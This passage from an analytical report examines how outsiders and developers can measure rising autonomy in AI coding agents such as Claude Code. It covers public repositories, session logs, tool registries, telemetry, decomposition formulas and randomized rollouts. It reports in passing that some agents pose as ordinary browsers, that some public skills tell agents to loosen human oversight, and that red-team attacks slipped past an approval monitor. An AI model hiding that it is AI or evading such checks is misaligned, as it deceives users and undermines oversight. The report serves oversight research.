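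## What outsiders can measure without the developer's help

Most of these measurements need the developer's logs. If the developer doesn't publish those logs, researchers, customers and regulators have to use *proxies*, which are quantities they can count themselves that should change when exercised autonomy does.

Every proxy misses some agent activity or counts some activity that isn't by agents. This matters less for tracking drift if the error rate stays the same. Suppose agents write 10 of every 100 code changes one year and 20 the next, and a researcher detects half of them. The counts, 5 and 10, still show the doubling. But if more agents stop signing their work and the researcher detects only a quarter in the second year, the count stays at 5 even though the agents' share doubled.

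### Public code repositories

Coding agents leave traces in the projects they work on. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, searched GitHub, a site that hosts public code, for three of them:

- configuration files that tell an agent how to work in the project
- settings that keep such files out of the public copy
- commits (saved changes to the code) and pull requests (proposed changes) that name an agent as author or co-author

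Anyone can collect these through GitHub's public interface. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) and *Agentic Much?* (2026) report earlier results from the same team, so there is already a short series.

| Measured | Projects | Share with traces of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | Created before September 2025 | 15–19% |
| February 2026 | Created before September 2025 | 22–29% |
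| April 2026 | Created before September 2025 | 26–33% |
| April 2026 | Created since then | 72–76% |

The lower figure in each range counts only projects with a visible trace of an agent, and the higher one allows for agents that do not sign their work. Of the newer projects with configuration files, 73% also had commits that named an agent. The researchers assumed that the search for signed commits finds the same share of agent-using projects without configuration files. It had found 1,510 such newer projects, so they divided by 0.73 to estimate about 2,062, which raises the total from 72% to 76%.

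The share of projects with traces of agent use is a poor measure of drift, because a project that tried an agent once in 2025 still counts in 2026. The share of commits that agents make is more useful, because it can fall as well as rise. Among projects that use agents, the median share was close to 30% in newer projects and 10% in older ones.

The commit share is probably an underestimate, by a growing margin. Users can easily turn off Claude Code's signature, and some agents may never sign. Robbes and colleagues also found that the median commit without an agent's name added 29 lines in newer projects and 10 in older ones. They find it implausible that people suddenly began writing so much more, and suspect that agents wrote many of these commits.

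The sample of newer projects may overstate agent use, because a project needed at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code within a few months to qualify, which is easier to reach with an agent. Many of the projects were also AI tools themselves. Following a fixed set of older projects avoids this problem but misses growth that comes from new ones.

A signed commit looks the same whether a person approved every step or left the whole run unsupervised. Outsiders can therefore tell from repositories that people are delegating more work, but not whether they are checking it less.

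### Published agent sessions

Some programmers publish full transcripts of their work with agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects these from people who use a logging tool made by Entire.io, which saves each session to the project's public repository and records which lines of code the agent wrote. The September 2026 version has almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users. It covers eight widely used agents from different companies, a range that no single AI company's logs could cover.

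An outsider can use these transcripts to calculate many of the figures that a developer can calculate from its own logs. The table compares the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat with the figures Anthropic published in February.

| | Anthropic | SWE-chat, January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile turn | Over 45 minutes at its January peak | 55 minutes |
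| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | 4.5% |
| Turns in which Claude stops to ask a question | More than users interrupt | About 3%, fewer than users interrupt |

The last row contradicts Anthropic's finding that Claude asks questions more often than people interrupt it. The two studies may define a question differently. Baumann and colleagues illustrate their definition with Claude Code's built-in tool for asking the user, so they may have missed questions that Claude writes as ordinary text.

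SWE-chat reports that the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Over the whole period, interruptions, questions from the agent and users' corrections stayed fairly stable. Users corrected the agent or reported a failure after roughly 46% of prompts, even in sessions where it wrote nearly all the code. If these figures are right, people handed over more of the writing without steering less. However, a language model labeled the corrections, and its labels matched human judgment only 79% of the time.

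The sample also changed as it grew. Between the April and September releases, the number of repositories rose from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. The share of agent-written code that was committed rose from 44% to 59%, but the new contributors could explain this as much as better agents. Entire.io's own repository still accounts for about 16% of sessions. An analyst could reduce the effect of the changing sample by following the same people over time, since 78% of users contributed more than one session.

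Volunteers who log their sessions are early adopters and probably delegate more than most people. Public repositories leave out sessions in which the user threw away everything the agent did, so those failed attempts are missing from the data. Together, these biases make delegation look more common and more successful than it is.

Other collections can show whether a pattern holds beyond Entire.io's users. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines an early version of SWE-chat with 14,789 sessions exported through a different tool, SpecStory, some from as early as September 2024. *SWE-Together* (2026) draws on several more donated collections, including DataClaw.

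### Registries of agent tools

An agent can take only the actions its tools allow. Many tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Developers publish small programs called MCP servers, each offering one or more tools, and outsiders can count these servers and their downloads.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) used a language model to sort 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 into tools that read information, tools that reason about it, and *action tools*, which change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Human reviewers agreed with the model's labels 81% of the time. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. Among tools from registered companies, they rose from 21% to 71%.

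Action tools made up only 36% of published tools, so counting listings gives a very different picture from counting downloads. Many listed servers do not work. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) tested 400 randomly chosen servers from a registry, and only 48.8% responded properly. Servers can also stop working after publication. In *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), the share of remotely hosted servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks.

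Download counts are closer to use but can still mislead. Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 servers to download figures, and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. If one person installs a browser server with 20 action tools and a search server with two reading tools, action tools make up 91% of the total, even if the person only searches. A download also does not show that an agent called any of the server's tools, and one automated system may install the same server many times.

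Most of what coding agents do doesn't involve a registry. Tools from MCP servers account for only 1.4% of the 2 million tool calls in SWE-chat, because agents mostly use the file-editing and command-line tools built into their harnesses. The rise from 27% to 65% probably overstates the growth in exercised autonomy, since it measures what people equipped their agents to do rather than what the agents did.

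Registries are more useful for early warning of new kinds of action. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added calendar tools to their products.

Two other sources are closer to actual use. *MCP-Eco* (2026) collects 9,200 configuration entries from public projects, showing which servers each project has set up. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) examines whether applications built on these tools ask for approval before acting. Developers also share *skills*, which are reusable instruction files for agents. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) found that about one in 17 of 1.53 million public English-language skills contains an instruction that loosens human oversight.

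### Web traffic that identifies itself as an agent

When an agent visits a website, it sends requests that normally include a *user-agent string*, a short text naming the program that sent them. A website owner can count the requests that name an agent. Cloudflare (2026), which handles traffic for many sites, can do this on a much larger scale, and it tracks AI bots and agents on its public Radar site. If people send agents to do more on the web, the agents' share of requests should rise.

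The count depends on agents identifying themselves, and many do not. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Only seven publish a stable user-agent string and a range of IP addresses that a website could use to verify it. Six explicitly present themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers, and 21 do not document any default disclosure that they are AI.

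Only seven of the 30 agents can be identified, so the counts of agent traffic are too low by an unknown amount. Multiplying by 30/7 would not correct them, because it assumes that all 30 agents generate equal traffic. If the seven produce 80% of agent traffic, the true figure is 1.25 times the count, but if they produce 10%, it is 10 times the count.

The trend in identified agent traffic can be wrong in either direction, since the count rises whenever an existing agent starts to identify itself. In 2025, ChatGPT's agent was the only one of the 30 that signed its requests cryptographically, which lets websites verify their source. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a list of signed agents that developers can apply to join. A jump in identified traffic after a large developer joins would be little evidence of how people use its agent.

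Counts of all automated traffic have the opposite problem, because they include many programs that no one would call agents. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* says that agent traffic passed a threshold because more than half of internet traffic is now non-human. In June 2026, 52% of requests from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify were collecting data for training AI, up from 22% in spring 2025. A company that trains more models can raise the non-human share without anyone delegating a task to an agent.

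Websites may eventually be able to recognize agents by their behavior. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) presents a method for identifying web agents from several kinds of technical evidence. Researchers could apply such a method to a sample of traffic to estimate how many agents don't identify themselves. Until then, agent counts from web traffic are best read as a minimum.

### Surveys of organizations

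Outsiders can use surveys to learn about private systems they cannot observe. In October, Zorz (2026) reported in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said AI in their organizations now decides and acts on matters that a person would have had to approve a year before.

The 70% figure needs caution as evidence of rising autonomy. Zorz gives the number and type of respondents but doesn't say who ran the survey or how they recruited people. The expert comment comes from an executive at Illumio, a security vendor. If a security company paid for the survey, it had an interest in alarming answers. Without knowing the sponsor, the recruitment method and the exact questions, no one can judge how far the 70% applies beyond those respondents, or repeat the survey next year to see whether it has changed.

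The question is also very broad, so a company that lets an agent reset passwords would count the same as one that lets it reconfigure its servers. When asked about specific cases, only about three in ten organizations said they would let an agent investigate a security incident or change a live system with nobody checking its work. Wording also mattered in another answer, with 84% saying they could see how AI accesses their data and systems but only 49% saying they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

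Stein cites a survey of practitioners who build or run agents that gives almost the opposite impression. Among those deploying agents, 68% typically allowed no more than ten steps before a person intervened. Both results could be true, since an organization may remove one approval and still keep tight limits on its agents.

Surveys that ask whether any approval step has disappeared probably overstate the change in autonomy. But managers may not know which agents their staff use, which would lead surveys to understate it. A survey would track drift better if it asked the same organizations each year whether a person must approve each of a short list of actions, such as sending an email to a customer or making a payment.

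### Telemetry that customers export

Business customers can often export records of what their own agents do. They know which employees ran which sessions and can sometimes see whether a person approved each action. Customers who can see approvals could track the number per 100 actions from one release to the next.

Jellyfish Research combined Claude Code telemetry from many companies. The 99.9th percentile of turn length held steady at about 70 to 100 minutes with Claude Opus 4.6. With Opus 4.7 it rose above 150 minutes soon after release, then settled near 90 by late April 2026. A company that looked only at the first weeks would have mistaken a burst of experimentation for a lasting rise.

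Jellyfish's turn times are probably too long, because they were measured from the start of a turn to its end, including periods when the agent was idle. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. The telemetry also had no field that directly showed whether a session was interactive or run by a script, so some long turns may have come from scripts.

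Jellyfish's measure of supervision is harder to interpret because it depends on how long the turn is. Jellyfish calculated the share of each turn in which a person was actively involved, and classed 30% or less as low supervision. Only 9% of the shorter turns had low supervision, compared with 83% of the longest. But two minutes of attention is 40% of a five-minute turn and about 2% of a 90-minute one, so a longer turn can be classed as low supervision even if the person gave it just as much attention.

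Companies that buy tools to measure their programmers' work may also use agents more intensively than average, and their data leave out people who use agents at home. Exported telemetry is still the best evidence available outside the developer about a single company's own agents.

### Bounding a trend with two proxies

Combining two proxies can help when one overestimates and the other underestimates. For example, an outsider might want to know how much Claude Code's longest turns have grown since early January 2026, when Anthropic put the 99.9th percentile at just over 45 minutes.

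SWE-chat puts the longest turns at 55 minutes for January to September, and Jellyfish puts them at about 90 minutes for late April. If the first figure is too low and the second too high, the longest turns have grown from 45 minutes by between 22% and about 100%.

The medians give some support for these directions. SWE-chat's median turn is shorter than Anthropic's, while Jellyfish's is longer, at one minute. But Jellyfish's method counts in whole minutes, so it can't record a shorter turn. The upper limit is fairly secure, because waiting time can only lengthen a turn. If waiting took up two fifths of each of Jellyfish's longest turns, the 90 minutes would fall to 54, almost exactly SWE-chat's figure.

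The lower limit is less certain because people who volunteer their sessions may give agents longer tasks than most users do. If so, the true figure could be below 55 minutes, with little or no growth since January. The starting point comes from the peak of Anthropic's series, just before a dip, so growth measured from February would look larger.

Neither SWE-chat nor Jellyfish shows a clear, lasting climb in the longest turns. Their length fluctuates in SWE-chat, and a spike in Jellyfish subsided. Together the two sources are better evidence than either alone, because idle time would have to change in step with a quite different bias among volunteers to produce the same result. An outsider could reasonably conclude that Claude Code's longest turns had not tripled by spring 2026, but could not rule out that they had doubled.

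### Which signals outsiders can see

| Signal | What outsiders can find out | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Default permissions | Nearly everything, from documentation and test accounts | How many sessions start in each mode |
| Share of delegated use | Agents' share of signed commits in public code, and how volunteers use them | Private code and the mix of use in chat products |
| Length of unattended runs | A rough range for coding agents whose users share data | Most scheduled and scripted runs, and consumer agents |
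| Human confirmations | Interruptions and questions in published sessions, and approvals within one customer's own company | Approval rates and standing "always allow" rules across all users |

The largest gap in public data on delegated use is everything outside coding. Johnston and colleagues could compare Codex with ChatGPT only because OpenAI holds the logs for both products, and no public source would let anyone else do the same. Consumer agents such as Dots are even harder to measure, because they leave no public record of how long they worked or what they asked.

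Outsiders may see more of some coding work than the developer does. Anthropic excluded Claude Code use through other companies' code editors from its study, partly because it cannot follow those sessions from beginning to end. A customer's records or a volunteer's transcript might cover those sessions.

Outsiders can test whether people notice dangerous actions before approving them by recruiting participants for an experiment, as Yan did, and an employer can give its own staff planted test items. Only the developer can run the same test on a representative sample of the product's users at every release.

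## Telling planned product decisions from unplanned drift

A planned rise in autonomy and an unplanned one can produce identical numbers, so an investigator needs the company's records to tell whether anyone intended the change. The timing of the rise, a breakdown of which users changed, and experiments can then help identify the cause.

### Four tests for intent

To find out whether someone considered a rise in autonomy and accepted it, an investigator can ask four questions, in order:

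1. Did a dated change to the model, the product or its defaults come before the rise?
2. Does a record show that someone decided to make that change?
3. Did the record state an aim concerning autonomy, such as longer runs or fewer approvals?
4. Did anyone review what the extra autonomy might do?

A "no" to any of the first three questions points to drift. A "no" to only the fourth means that the company wanted more autonomy and didn't check the consequences, which is a careless decision rather than drift.

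Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* is good practice material because it gives dates and reasons for three changes in spring 2026. Users had complained that Claude Code was getting worse, which Anthropic traced to these changes, none of them aimed at autonomy.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium. The company wanted to cut delays so long that the program seemed frozen, and it explained the change to users in the product. If less thinking also led the agent to ask fewer questions, that effect was unplanned. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see, and the company reversed the change on April 7.

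Anthropic's March 26 change had an effect that nobody decided on. The change was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a person returned to a session that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it also cleared the reasoning on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions.

On April 16, Anthropic tried to make its model less wordy by adding an instruction to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. Several weeks of testing had shown no drop in performance, but a broader test later found a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20. Anthropic's account covers coding quality and doesn't mention oversight, although shorter messages between actions also give a person watching less information.

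The August switch to auto mode as the default passes all four tests. Anthropic announced it a week ahead, said one purpose was longer autonomous work, and published its safety test results.

| Change in Claude Code in 2026 | Dated change | Recorded decision | Aim concerning autonomy | Review of the extra autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, March 4 | Yes | Yes | No, the aim was speed | No, tests covered quality and speed |
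| Reasoning cleared on every turn, March 26 | Yes | No, it was a bug | No | No |
| Shorter messages, April 16 | Yes | Yes | No, the aim was brevity | No, tests covered performance |
| Auto mode by default, August 14 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A "no" in the table means only that Anthropic published nothing of the kind. Its staff may have discussed autonomy in documents that outsiders can't see. An investigator inside the company should also check the date of each record, because it is easy to come up with an aim after the result is known.

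Some decisions take months to carry out and have no single date. In January 2026, OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex. By early April, it produced about 20% of their output tokens, and within another month about 75%, according to Johnston and colleagues. OpenAI was running an internal campaign at the time to spread Codex across the company's work, so someone had decided that staff should delegate more. That decision did not necessarily cover how carefully staff would check the results, so a fall in checking during the campaign could still be drift.

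### Steps and climbs

When records are missing or incomplete, plotting an indicator over time seems to offer a quick way to infer why it changed. If the indicator jumps on the day of a release, the release probably caused it. If it climbs steadily between releases, the cause might be a change in users' habits, which nobody planned.

Anthropic took the smooth growth of Claude Code's longest turns as a sign that better models were not the only cause. But smooth growth is not always drift, because several kinds of planned change also produce smooth curves.

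Staged rollouts are the simplest example of a planned change that can look like drift. Suppose a new setting raises the auto-approval rate by 10 percentage points for everyone who receives it, and the developer gives it to another 10% of users each week. The average rate then climbs by one point a week for ten weeks, although each user's rate jumps only once. Gradual rollouts are good practice, so careful developers will produce more of these smooth curves. After its problems in the spring, Anthropic promised more gradual rollouts for changes that could make the model less capable.

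Overlapping changes also make planned decisions harder to tell from drift. The three spring changes reached different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

Frequent small updates can also add up to a smooth climb. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's efficiency improves daily. If 60 updates each lengthened runs by 1%, runs would end up about 82% longer, and no single day would stand out. The four tests handle this case poorly because each update could have a date, a record and a reason. The total increase would still be drift if nobody had considered it.

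User growth also changes how a product is used gradually, because newcomers arrive a few at a time. Weekly Codex users increased more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026, and Johnston and colleagues found that growth was fastest among people who are not developers. New Mac and Windows apps came out over the same period. A launch like that can gradually change the mix of users over the following months.

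People also need time to discover what a new model can do. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* (Melas-Kyriazi) reports that developers with access to better models initially did more work of the same difficulty and moved on to harder tasks only after four to six weeks. The study covers 500 companies that used Cursor, an AI code editor, between July 2025 and March 2026. Messages per user rose 44%, with highly complex messages up 68% and simple ones up 22%. Cursor published the findings about its own product, and the period included only two major model releases, so the exact lag is uncertain. If it is roughly right, an indicator could start rising a month after the model release that caused the increase.

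A sudden jump in autonomy does not prove that someone decided to increase it, because a new model can ask fewer questions from its first day purely as a by-product of its training.

A smooth climb is therefore good evidence against a single change that reached everyone at once and took effect immediately, but it is little evidence of whether the climb was intended. A developer can learn more by lining up its data by the day each user received a change instead of by calendar date. In the staged rollout example, the indicator would then jump 10 points on the day of the change. If it was already climbing before that day, something else must also have been pushing it up. Usually only the developer can do this analysis, because it requires knowing which version each user had on each date.

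### Separating a change in users from a change in behavior

To find out how much of a change in a total is a mix effect, an analyst divides users into groups and applies this formula:

**Change in total = sum of (change in group's share × group's average rate) + sum of (change in group's rate × group's average share)**

A group's *share* is its fraction of all users, and its *rate* is the indicator's value within the group. "Average" means halfway between the earlier and later values. The first sum is the mix effect, and the second is the within-group effect, meaning the change in behavior.

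Suppose 80% of a product's users are new and 20% are experienced, and all of them run the same number of sessions. New users auto-approve everything in 20% of their sessions, and experienced users in 40%. A year later, the split is 60/40 and the rates are 22% and 46%.

| | Share of users | Auto-approved sessions | Mix effect (points) | Change in behavior (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New users | 80% → 60% | 20% → 22% | −0.20 × 21 = −4.2 | 2 × 0.70 = +1.4 |
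| Experienced users | 20% → 40% | 40% → 46% | 0.20 × 43 = +8.6 | 6 × 0.30 = +1.8 |
| All users | 100% | 24% → 31.6% | **+4.4** | **+3.2** |

The total rose by 7.6 points, but only 3.2 of those came from changes within the groups. The other 4.4 came from the larger share of experienced users.

The formula uses averages so that the mix effect and the change in behavior add up to the total change. With the earlier rates and shares instead, the mix effect would be 4.0 points and the change in behavior 2.8, leaving 0.8 points unassigned because the group that grew was also the group whose rate rose most. Using averages splits those 0.8 points equally between the two effects.

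The opposite problem, in which a change in the mix of users hides drift, is more dangerous because a steady or falling total gives no one a reason to investigate. Suppose sessions are split evenly between new users, who auto-approve 20% of theirs, and experienced users, who auto-approve 40%, for a total of 30%. After a surge of sign-ups, new users account for 80% of sessions, and the two rates have risen to 24% and 48%. The total falls slightly to 28.8%, even though each group's rate has risen by a fifth. The change in behavior added 5.4 points to the total, and the influx of new users subtracted 6.6.

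The result depends on how the analyst defines the groups, and grouping users by experience can hide drift. For example, 100 people might sign up on the same day and auto-approve 20% of their sessions at first, then 40% a year later, when they all count as experienced. If new users always auto-approve 20% and experienced users always auto-approve 40%, the formula attributes the entire rise to a change in the mix of users, even though all 100 people changed their behavior. An investigation of drift should detect this kind of gradual loosening with experience.

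Grouping people by sign-up month avoids this, because nobody can move from one month to another. The example then has a single group whose share never changes, so the formula attributes the whole 20-point rise to behavior. But some people will leave. Anthropic's *Learning curves* report notes that its data on long-standing users omit everyone who signed up and then stopped. If cautious people are more likely to quit, the remaining users will look less cautious even if none of them has changed. Following only the accounts that are active in both periods solves that problem but leaves out newcomers.

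The type of work should also be accounted for. In Claude Code, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. If the agent takes more actions per request on some types of work than on others, a shift like this will change the average even if people delegate each type exactly as before.

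Such adjustments made a large difference in the same study. Each prompt led to about five actions when the person seemed to be a novice at the task and about 12, or 140% more, when the person seemed to be an expert. After Anthropic adjusted for the type of work, the estimated value of the task, the month, the person's occupation and the model family, each step up its five-point scale of expertise came with 9% more actions. Compounded over the four steps from novice to expert, that is about 41% more, so much of the original gap probably came from differences other than expertise.

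### Why Claude Code scores higher than chat

The same reasoning applies to the 0.37-point gap between Claude Code and Anthropic's chat and Cowork products on the Economic Index's five-point autonomy scale. Anthropic attributes about two thirds of the gap to people delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest to differences in what people use the products to make.

Claude Code scored higher than chat or Cowork for 26 of 31 types of output, with a gap of 0.53 points for scripts and snippets of code. Blog posts show the difference in working style clearly, because people ask for similar posts in both places. The median conversation that produced one took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, while the median Claude Code session contained a single prompt from the person.

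A better model could explain part of the gap, because the most capable models, in the Opus class, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions and only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. When Anthropic compared only sessions that used Sonnet, a less capable class, the gap shrank to 0.26 points. The drop of about 0.11 points could be due to the model, though people who choose Sonnet may also bring different work. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

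The comparison does not show that Claude Code causes people to delegate more, because people choose which product to open. Someone who wants to hand over a blog post may choose Claude Code, while someone who wants to shape every paragraph may stay in chat. Including Cowork in the comparison group probably makes the gap look smaller, since Cowork is also an agent.

*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by matching requests. It uses data from the AI company Perplexity, which offers a question-answering product called Search and an agent called Computer. The paper compares 10,000 pairs of sessions that began with nearly identical requests, one in each product. Computer worked on its own for 26 minutes per session, and Search for 33 seconds. In their follow-up messages, people gave Computer fewer step-by-step instructions than they gave Search, and more often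 checked its work or asked it to extend that work.

Matching queries across the two products rules out the explanation that people bring bigger tasks to the agent, but two people who type the same words may still want different things. One person who types "Compare these three suppliers" in Search might want a quick summary, while another who types it in Computer might want a finished spreadsheet.

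Exercised autonomy can rise when people move from chat to an agent, even with no new model and no change in either product. If a fifth of all conversations moved from chat and Cowork to Claude Code and each product's average stayed the same, the overall score would rise by about 0.07 points. An analyst who groups usage by product would call this a mix effect, but for tracking drift it is more useful to treat it as a change in behavior, because the same person now hands over work they used to do with the system. To see such changes, the developer should follow individual people across all its products.

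### When a company adopts what users were already doing

The four tests are hardest to apply when drift comes first and the decision later, as with users' loosened settings in Claude Code. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off and 49.5% of command-line users had pre-approved some shell commands, a share that was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. If that pace had been constant, the share would have been about 25% in early January. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

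These figures don't show exactly how fast supervision was falling. A rule stays in a user's settings until someone removes it, so the share can keep rising even if people's daily habits are stable. Anthropic also doesn't break the figures down by sign-up date. If new users are less likely to have written a rule, their arrival would have held the share down, and established users would have loosened their settings faster than the overall share suggests.

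The rise fails the first three tests. Anthropic chose to offer allow-rules and a mode without permission checks, but no release turned these on for half of its users. Each person decided for their own computer, and nobody decided that half of the product's users should stop approving certain commands, so the rise was drift.

When Anthropic announced the new default in August, it cited the loosened settings as evidence that manual approval was not working, so it had clearly considered the rise. It had also done a serious review, which included the experiment with paid testers and a two-week effort by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack the machine check. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models through malicious instructions succeeded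 in auto mode.

There is a good argument that this decision ended the drift, because someone responsible looked at the rise, weighed the risks and accepted a new arrangement. In one respect, the decision also reversed the earlier loosening. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, so a command that had run unchecked under such a rule now goes to the machine check. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks.

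One of the argument's three weaknesses is its standard of comparison. Anthropic set out to test whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, and the average user had already stopped paying much attention. That standard was reasonable for deciding what to do next, since careful reviewers were rare. But if every review compares a new default with current habits, each round of drift lowers the standard for the next.

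The switch was also optional for the users who had loosened their settings the most. Those who had set Claude Code to start without permission checks could decline it and continue as before.

The third weakness is that a new default can change how people use the product in ways that nobody reviewed. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* includes a simple model that helps explain why. Delegating to an agent takes more effort at the start and end than using a chat assistant, because the person has to specify the task and review the result, but it takes less effort per step. Delegating saves effort on any task with more steps than this:

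**(agent's fixed effort − chat's fixed effort) ÷ (chat's effort per step − agent's effort per step)**

Suppose the fixed effort is 10 minutes with the agent and 2 with chat. Each step takes 3 minutes of the person's time in chat and 2 with the agent, partly because they have to answer permission prompts. The agent takes 8 more minutes of fixed effort and saves 1 minute per step, so it breaks even at eight steps. If a machine check removes most of the prompts and cuts the person's time with the agent to 1 minute per step, the saving doubles and the break-even point falls to four steps. Tasks with five, six or seven steps now go to the agent, although the company only decided to change who approves the agent's actions.

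The August decision appears to have ended the drift it examined, the shift away from human approval in sessions that moved to auto mode. It did not cover users who kept permission checks off or later growth in the size of the tasks people hand over. In the announcement, Anthropic presents runs of several hours as a benefit but doesn't give a length beyond which it would look again.

If a company accepts a rise in autonomy only after it has happened, the rise should stay on the record as drift, with the date it became visible and the date someone accepted it. Otherwise, a company could relabel any unplanned rise as planned by announcing it afterwards. The time between the two dates shows how long autonomy can rise at that company before anyone takes responsibility for it.

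### Experiments that separate the causes

Records and breakdowns cannot separate some causes. If a new model and a new version of the harness come out on the same day, no chart of real usage can show how much each contributed to a change in autonomy. The developer can measure this by running all four combinations of the old and new models and harnesses on the same tasks.

Suppose the measure is the average number of actions an agent takes before it stops for a person, on a fixed set of 500 tasks:

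| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 actions | 60 actions |
| New model | 50 actions | 90 actions |

Together, the two changes added 50 actions. The new model added 10 with the old harness and 30 with the new one, for an average of 20. The new harness added 20 with the old model and 40 with the new one, for an average of 30. Because each change increased the other's effect, testing only the new model in the old harness would have shown 10 extra actions and missed most of the rise.

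The same approach works for smaller parts of a product. Anthropic found the cause of a 3% drop in performance by removing lines from Claude Code's built-in instructions and repeating its tests. It now plans to run a broad set of tests on every change to those instructions. If those tests also counted how often the agent stopped to ask a question, Anthropic would learn about unplanned changes in autonomy before release with little extra work.

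Such tests have to use the version that customers get. Two unrelated experiments slowed Anthropic's search for the bug that cleared the model's reasoning, and one of them hid the bug in most command-line sessions. The company took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public version.

Tests on fixed tasks can show how the model and harness behave, but the people in them are simulated or absent, so the tests won't show whether real users stop reading prompts or start delegating larger jobs. To find that out, the developer can randomly choose some users to receive a change later than everyone else.

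Suppose auto-approval rises from 24% to 34% of sessions among people who receive a new feature, and from 24% to 28% among those who have to wait for it. The feature caused about 6 points of the rise. The developer should look for drift in the other 4 points, which would have happened anyway. Those points may also reflect a new model or the time of year, so the developer would then apply the four tests to whatever else changed.

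Companies can randomize access to an AI product on a large scale. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzed experiments that Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company ran as part of their normal business, giving a random subset of their developers access to a coding assistant. Across 4,867 developers, those with access completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. The assistant only suggested code completions, so the experiments did not measure agents' autonomy, but the wide range shows that a small group would not be enough to estimate an effect precisely.

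Measuring a share is easier than measuring output. With 10,000 users in each group and one session per user, a difference between 30% and 32% auto-approval would be about three standard errors, which is hard to explain by chance. Measuring the longest runs takes far more data, since only about ten of 10,000 turns lie above the 99.9th percentile.

The waiting period should last at least two months if users take four to six weeks to change what they delegate. This raises an ethical problem when the developer believes the new version is safer, because some users would go without a protection. Keeping the group that waits small reduces the harm but makes the result less precise. Colleagues who share settings can also make the groups harder to compare, so it may be better to assign whole companies to each group.

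If a developer hasn't set up a waiting group, a staged rollout may provide a rough substitute. Claude Code's new default reached Enterprise customers later than individual subscribers, so an analyst could compare how much each group's run lengths changed in the weeks between the two releases. Because the two groups do different work, the comparison is fair only if their run lengths had been changing at a similar pace beforehand.

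*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* summarizes research on what happened when Cursor made its agent the default way to use the editor. Companies merged 39% more code changes with the new default. That figure measures output, and the companies could have produced more while supervising the agent just as closely. LeadDev reports a finding that is closer to delegated use. Nearly two thirds of users' first messages to the agent asked it to implement code, and the rest included requests to explain an error or draw up a plan. Comparing that fraction before and after the change, in companies with and without the new default, would show whether the default led people to hand over more work.

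## Setting baselines and thresholds for review

A developer can't investigate every fluctuation in an indicator, so it has to decide how large a rise should lead to a review. That means choosing which release to use as the baseline, whether that baseline can change, which groups of users get their own baselines, and what size of change matters. Each choice can make the same trend look alarming or trivial, which is a good reason to make them all before the data arrive.

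### Choosing the starting release

The best baseline is the last version of the product that someone examined and accepted. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to single agents in a report accompanying the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities. They call for monitoring that is independent of the agent and can detect whether it has drifted from the state its developer validated. If nobody has ever examined a product's autonomy, the developer has to start from the earliest period with reliable data and state that nobody had approved that level of autonomy.

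A baseline should cover several weeks and exclude about the first two months after a release, to avoid the early burst of experimentation and the slow move to harder tasks. But Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so the stable period between major models may last just a few weeks.

The developer also has to record what the baseline describes. Hsu and colleagues tie each agent profile to an exact combination of model version, harness, tools, credentials and operating environment, and to the time it was in force. Without such a record, a later analyst can't tell whether a new value comes from the same product.

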